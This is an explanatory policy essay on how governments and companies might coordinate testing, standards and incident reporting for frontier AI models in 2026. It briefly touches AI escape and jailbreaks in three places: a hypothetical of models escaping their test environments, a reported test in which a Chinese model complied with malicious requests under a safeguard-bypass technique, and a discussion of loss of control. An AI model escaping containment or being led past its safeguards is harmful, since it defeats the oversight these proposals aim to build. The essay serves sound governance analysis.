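On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the President of the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", though convening states is a much weaker power than stopping a release.

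The signatories of the call included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The call stayed open to other leaders, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries. The United States and China, whose governments have direct power over most leading developers, were not among them, nor were Britain, France, Japan and India.

Also on 21 September, OpenAI published its own plan, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, for linked national and international standards. The work would build on the national AI safety institutes and run through CAISI, the US testing office, and national industry bodies. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports, the standards could cover three subjects:

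- how much of a company's AI research happens without people, and how fast it advances;
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels.

OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. The proposal resembles the 1998 car agreement and is more modest than some of OpenAI's earlier ideas. In May the company supported a US-led governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI may have concluded that Washington would accept nothing stronger than voluntary standards, which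 would also suit a company that doesn't want to seek approval in 20 countries.

Nine governments and nine companies went a little further in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test tools and results. The signatories include France, Japan, Britain, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI.

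The declaration says that developers should comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" allows one government to accept another's standard, but nothing requires it to. The commitment on outside testing is weaker, since developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The declaration gives the network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a role in making methods and results more comparable. The network began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU, but without China. It can develop a common method, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model. On the scale above, AI has parts of a shared vocabulary and the beginnings of shared methods.

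The United States and China have taken a separate and narrower step. After their leaders' September summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Before the summit, officials had discussed notifying each other when an incident posed a national security risk, according to Curi (2026) in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*.

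Even a hotline between two countries requires both to use the same definitions. Suppose one country reports any model that escapes its test environment, while the other reports only escapes that cause damage. If the second country reports nothing for a year, the first can't tell whether the second had no escapes or had ten that did no damage.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

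### China's standards and its developers' tests

China's industry ministry counted nearly 200 key Chinese standards for AI in August, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). China's market regulator says the country has also led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 cover common matters such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

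These totals measure activity, and only a few of the standards are likely to concern severe dangers. The standard for generative AI services, with its 90 per cent pass mark, mainly covers what a chatbot tells the public. A model could refuse nearly all the questions it should and still be very good at breaking into networks.

In early November, Chinese officials announced plans for safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) relays a description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI that escapes human control. The reports it summarises contain no timetable or finished rules, so nobody can yet compare the plan with European or American law.

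Little is publicly known about whether Chinese companies test for dangerous abilities in ways similar to American developers. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI were among the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, but none of the three was among the 12 that had published one by December 2025. Chinese researchers do work on the same problems. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese commercial developers may run tests similar to the American ones without publishing them.

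Foreign testers can fill part of the gap, because many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The result is old and comes from an agency of a rival government, but any laboratory with the same weights and a description of the method could check it. Checking a result for a closed model requires the developer's help.

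### The claim that strict countries lose the lead

Opponents of national standards often argue that a country which regulates alone simply hands the lead to its rivals. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety standards slow the developers they bind.
2. Developers in rival countries will not slow down.
3. The rivals are close enough behind for the delay to matter.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the standards prevent.

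The first premise is true of most standards, but the size of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B and makes its developers test every finished model for 30 days. If they work on the next model during the tests, each release comes a month late but the delays don't accumulate, so A's released models stay five months ahead. If the rules instead slowed A's research by 5 per cent, B would gain 0.6 months a year and catch up in ten years. If they halved A's speed, B would catch up in one year. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a common test.

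The second premise is partly wrong about China, which already regulates public chatbots more tightly than the United States does. The premise could become true of research on the most capable models if each government treats the other's inaction as a reason to wait. Slowing A's developers also slows B's if B's companies train their models partly on answers from A's models.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the danger. A government might reasonably fear a rival army with better AI. But a country's six-month lead in AI does not protect its hospitals from a criminal who uses a domestic model, and a developer that loses control of its AI endangers its own country first.

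### Reasons for other countries to follow

A large market gives its regulator some power over foreign companies. If a developer earns $4 billion a year in the EU, a two-month delay for testing would cost it about $670 million in revenue, while leaving would cost it the full $4 billion every year. The developer would probably stay and take the test. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* says that OpenAI was the first US company to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

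European rules have spread further than this in other industries. China and India based their car exhaust limits on the European ones, and Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this spread the "Brussels effect". It works best when a company finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product.

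AI fits that condition only in part. A developer trains a model once, so a test done for European officials also produces information about the version Americans use. But the developer can release the same model in different places at different times. In 2024 Meta withheld some Llama models from Europe but released them elsewhere, citing uncertainty about European rules. The code of practice is also fairly easy to follow abroad because it lets companies define acceptable risk for themselves, so a common pass mark would be a harder test of Europe's influence.

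Restricting market access is least effective for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away may have no European revenue to lose. European regulators could still stop banks, hospitals and cloud companies from offering an untested model, which would make publishing it less attractive, but they could not prevent criminals from running private copies.

Self-interest may be a stronger motive for China than access to the European market. The Chinese government has little to gain from an AI system that nobody can control, and Xi told Trump that the technology must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But self-interest gives a government less reason to prevent harm abroad than harm at home. It may test models carefully for threats to its own power grid and care less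 about a free model that helps criminals attack foreign hospitals. Other countries would have to offer something in return for that wider testing, such as the same care with their own models.

### A world agency, or something smaller

An international agency could, in principle, hold every country to that bargain. Belfield (2024) gives the most detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would align the national systems and monitor them. A separate agreement would allow only countries with a certified system to import the most advanced chips. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

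Belfield's case depends on how few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield also assumes that dangerous models will continue to need enormous data centres, and accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the plan.

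Distillation already weakens that assumption. The distilled model in the earlier example needed 6 × 10^23 operations. A developer could train it in under six months on 100 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and inspectors looking for giant data centres would miss it. An agency would therefore be better at monitoring frontier models than at controlling the smaller models that follow.

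Chips are also an awkward reward for compliance. The United States already restricts China's access to them for strategic reasons, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that new restrictions caused friction at the Shenzhen meeting. China would have little reason to accept inspectors unless compliance brought it more chips.

The IAEA is also a less encouraging precedent than Altman's comparison suggests. It was founded in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made its inspections compulsory for most countries, opened for signature only in 1968. The treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to inspection. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, the two countries whose developers matter most.

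At the other extreme, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes only that the two governments exchange technical best practices on shared problems such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. Technical experts would join senior officials in the talks, which would avoid anything resembling an arms-control negotiation. This is realistic, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to test a model.

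A useful minimum would lie between the two and need no new agency:

- The countries that host frontier developers use the same severity levels for incidents and report the worst ones to each other.
- They publish a common method for a few tests, starting with cyberattacks.
- Each makes its own developers take those tests before publishing the weights of a highly capable model.
- Each publishes the scores in the same format.

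Only a handful of countries would have to agree at first, and none would have to trust another's approvals. Other countries could partly verify reports on open-weight models themselves. If a government reported that a model broke into 40 per cent of the test networks when the true figure was 64 per cent, foreign laboratories could download the model, repeat the test and expose the difference. It would be too late to recall the model, but that government's next report would be less credible. Foreign laboratories could not check closed models or those that companies use only internally in this way, so other countries would still depend on the home government's report.

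The third item is the most important and probably the hardest to negotiate. Only the developer's home government can act before the weights are public, yet the US testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-source policy out of the US-China talks. That might keep the talks going, but it would exclude the models that spread across borders most easily.
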